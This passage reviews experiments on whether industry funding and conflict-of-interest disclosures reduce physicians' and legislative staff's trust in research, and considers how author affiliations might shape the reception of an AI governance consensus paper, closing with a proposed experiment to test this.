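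NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the physicians knew the trials were not real and that the study was about funding disclosure. Some may therefore have given the sceptical answer they thought a good doctor should give.

Researchers in two later experiments hid the purpose from participants and found no clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, asked 354 French general practitioners to each read one summary from a set adapted from 75 real company-funded trials. Their confidence in the conclusion was 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the summary named the funder, and 0.4 points lower when it named both the funder and the authors' financial ties. The study had only enough readers to detect a large effect, and its margin of error allows for a drop of up to 1.3 points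 when both are named.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 393 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who saw company funding and an author who consulted for the company rated it 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.76, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards whether drug companies can influence study results, the psychiatrists' average agreement was 8.0 out of 10. A favourable result had a larger effect than the funding, lowering the credibility rating by 0.81 points.

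Differences in attention may explain why the three experiments disagree. Kesselheim's physicians knew what the study was about and could compare summaries with different funders, while the French and Dutch doctors read one summary and had no reason to look for the funder. If so, company affiliations may do little to reduce a casual reader's trust in an AI policy paper, but reduce it much more after a critic points them out. The consensus paper's promoters stressed its independence, which would have encouraged readers to make that comparison.

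It can be reasonable to trust company research less even when its visible methods look sound, because readers cannot see withheld data or unpublished failures. But The Incidental Economist points out that well-known scandals do not show how much less to trust it, or that other funders are free of conflicts. A drug trial has a method to grade, but an AI policy paper, such as a proposal for licensing, offers mostly arguments, so readers may rely more on who is making them.

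### From reviewers and legislators to diplomats

None of these experiments used AI governance papers or diplomats. The effect of fame is the most likely to carry over, especially to journalists and the public, who have less time and expertise than journal reviewers and so more reason to rely on an author's name.

The lobbying results are harder to apply to author lists. Lorenz thinks that mixed coalitions succeed partly because their members have ties to many legislators' districts. A professor at Tsinghua has no such ties, so an American senator can ignore the professor without losing votes. A diplomat may also think that a foreign scientist's government arranged or permitted the signature, and will often know more about how close the scientist is to that government than a title page shows.

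A direct test would be fairly simple. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislative staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of weighing its claims. Its author tested this by recruiting congressional staff in Washington for a simulation about health policy and varying the coalition's credibility. Researchers could do the same with an AI policy paper, keeping the text fixed while changing whether the authors include Chinese professors, company employees or neither. They should ask staff separately whether they believe the paper's warnings and what they expect Beijing to agree to.
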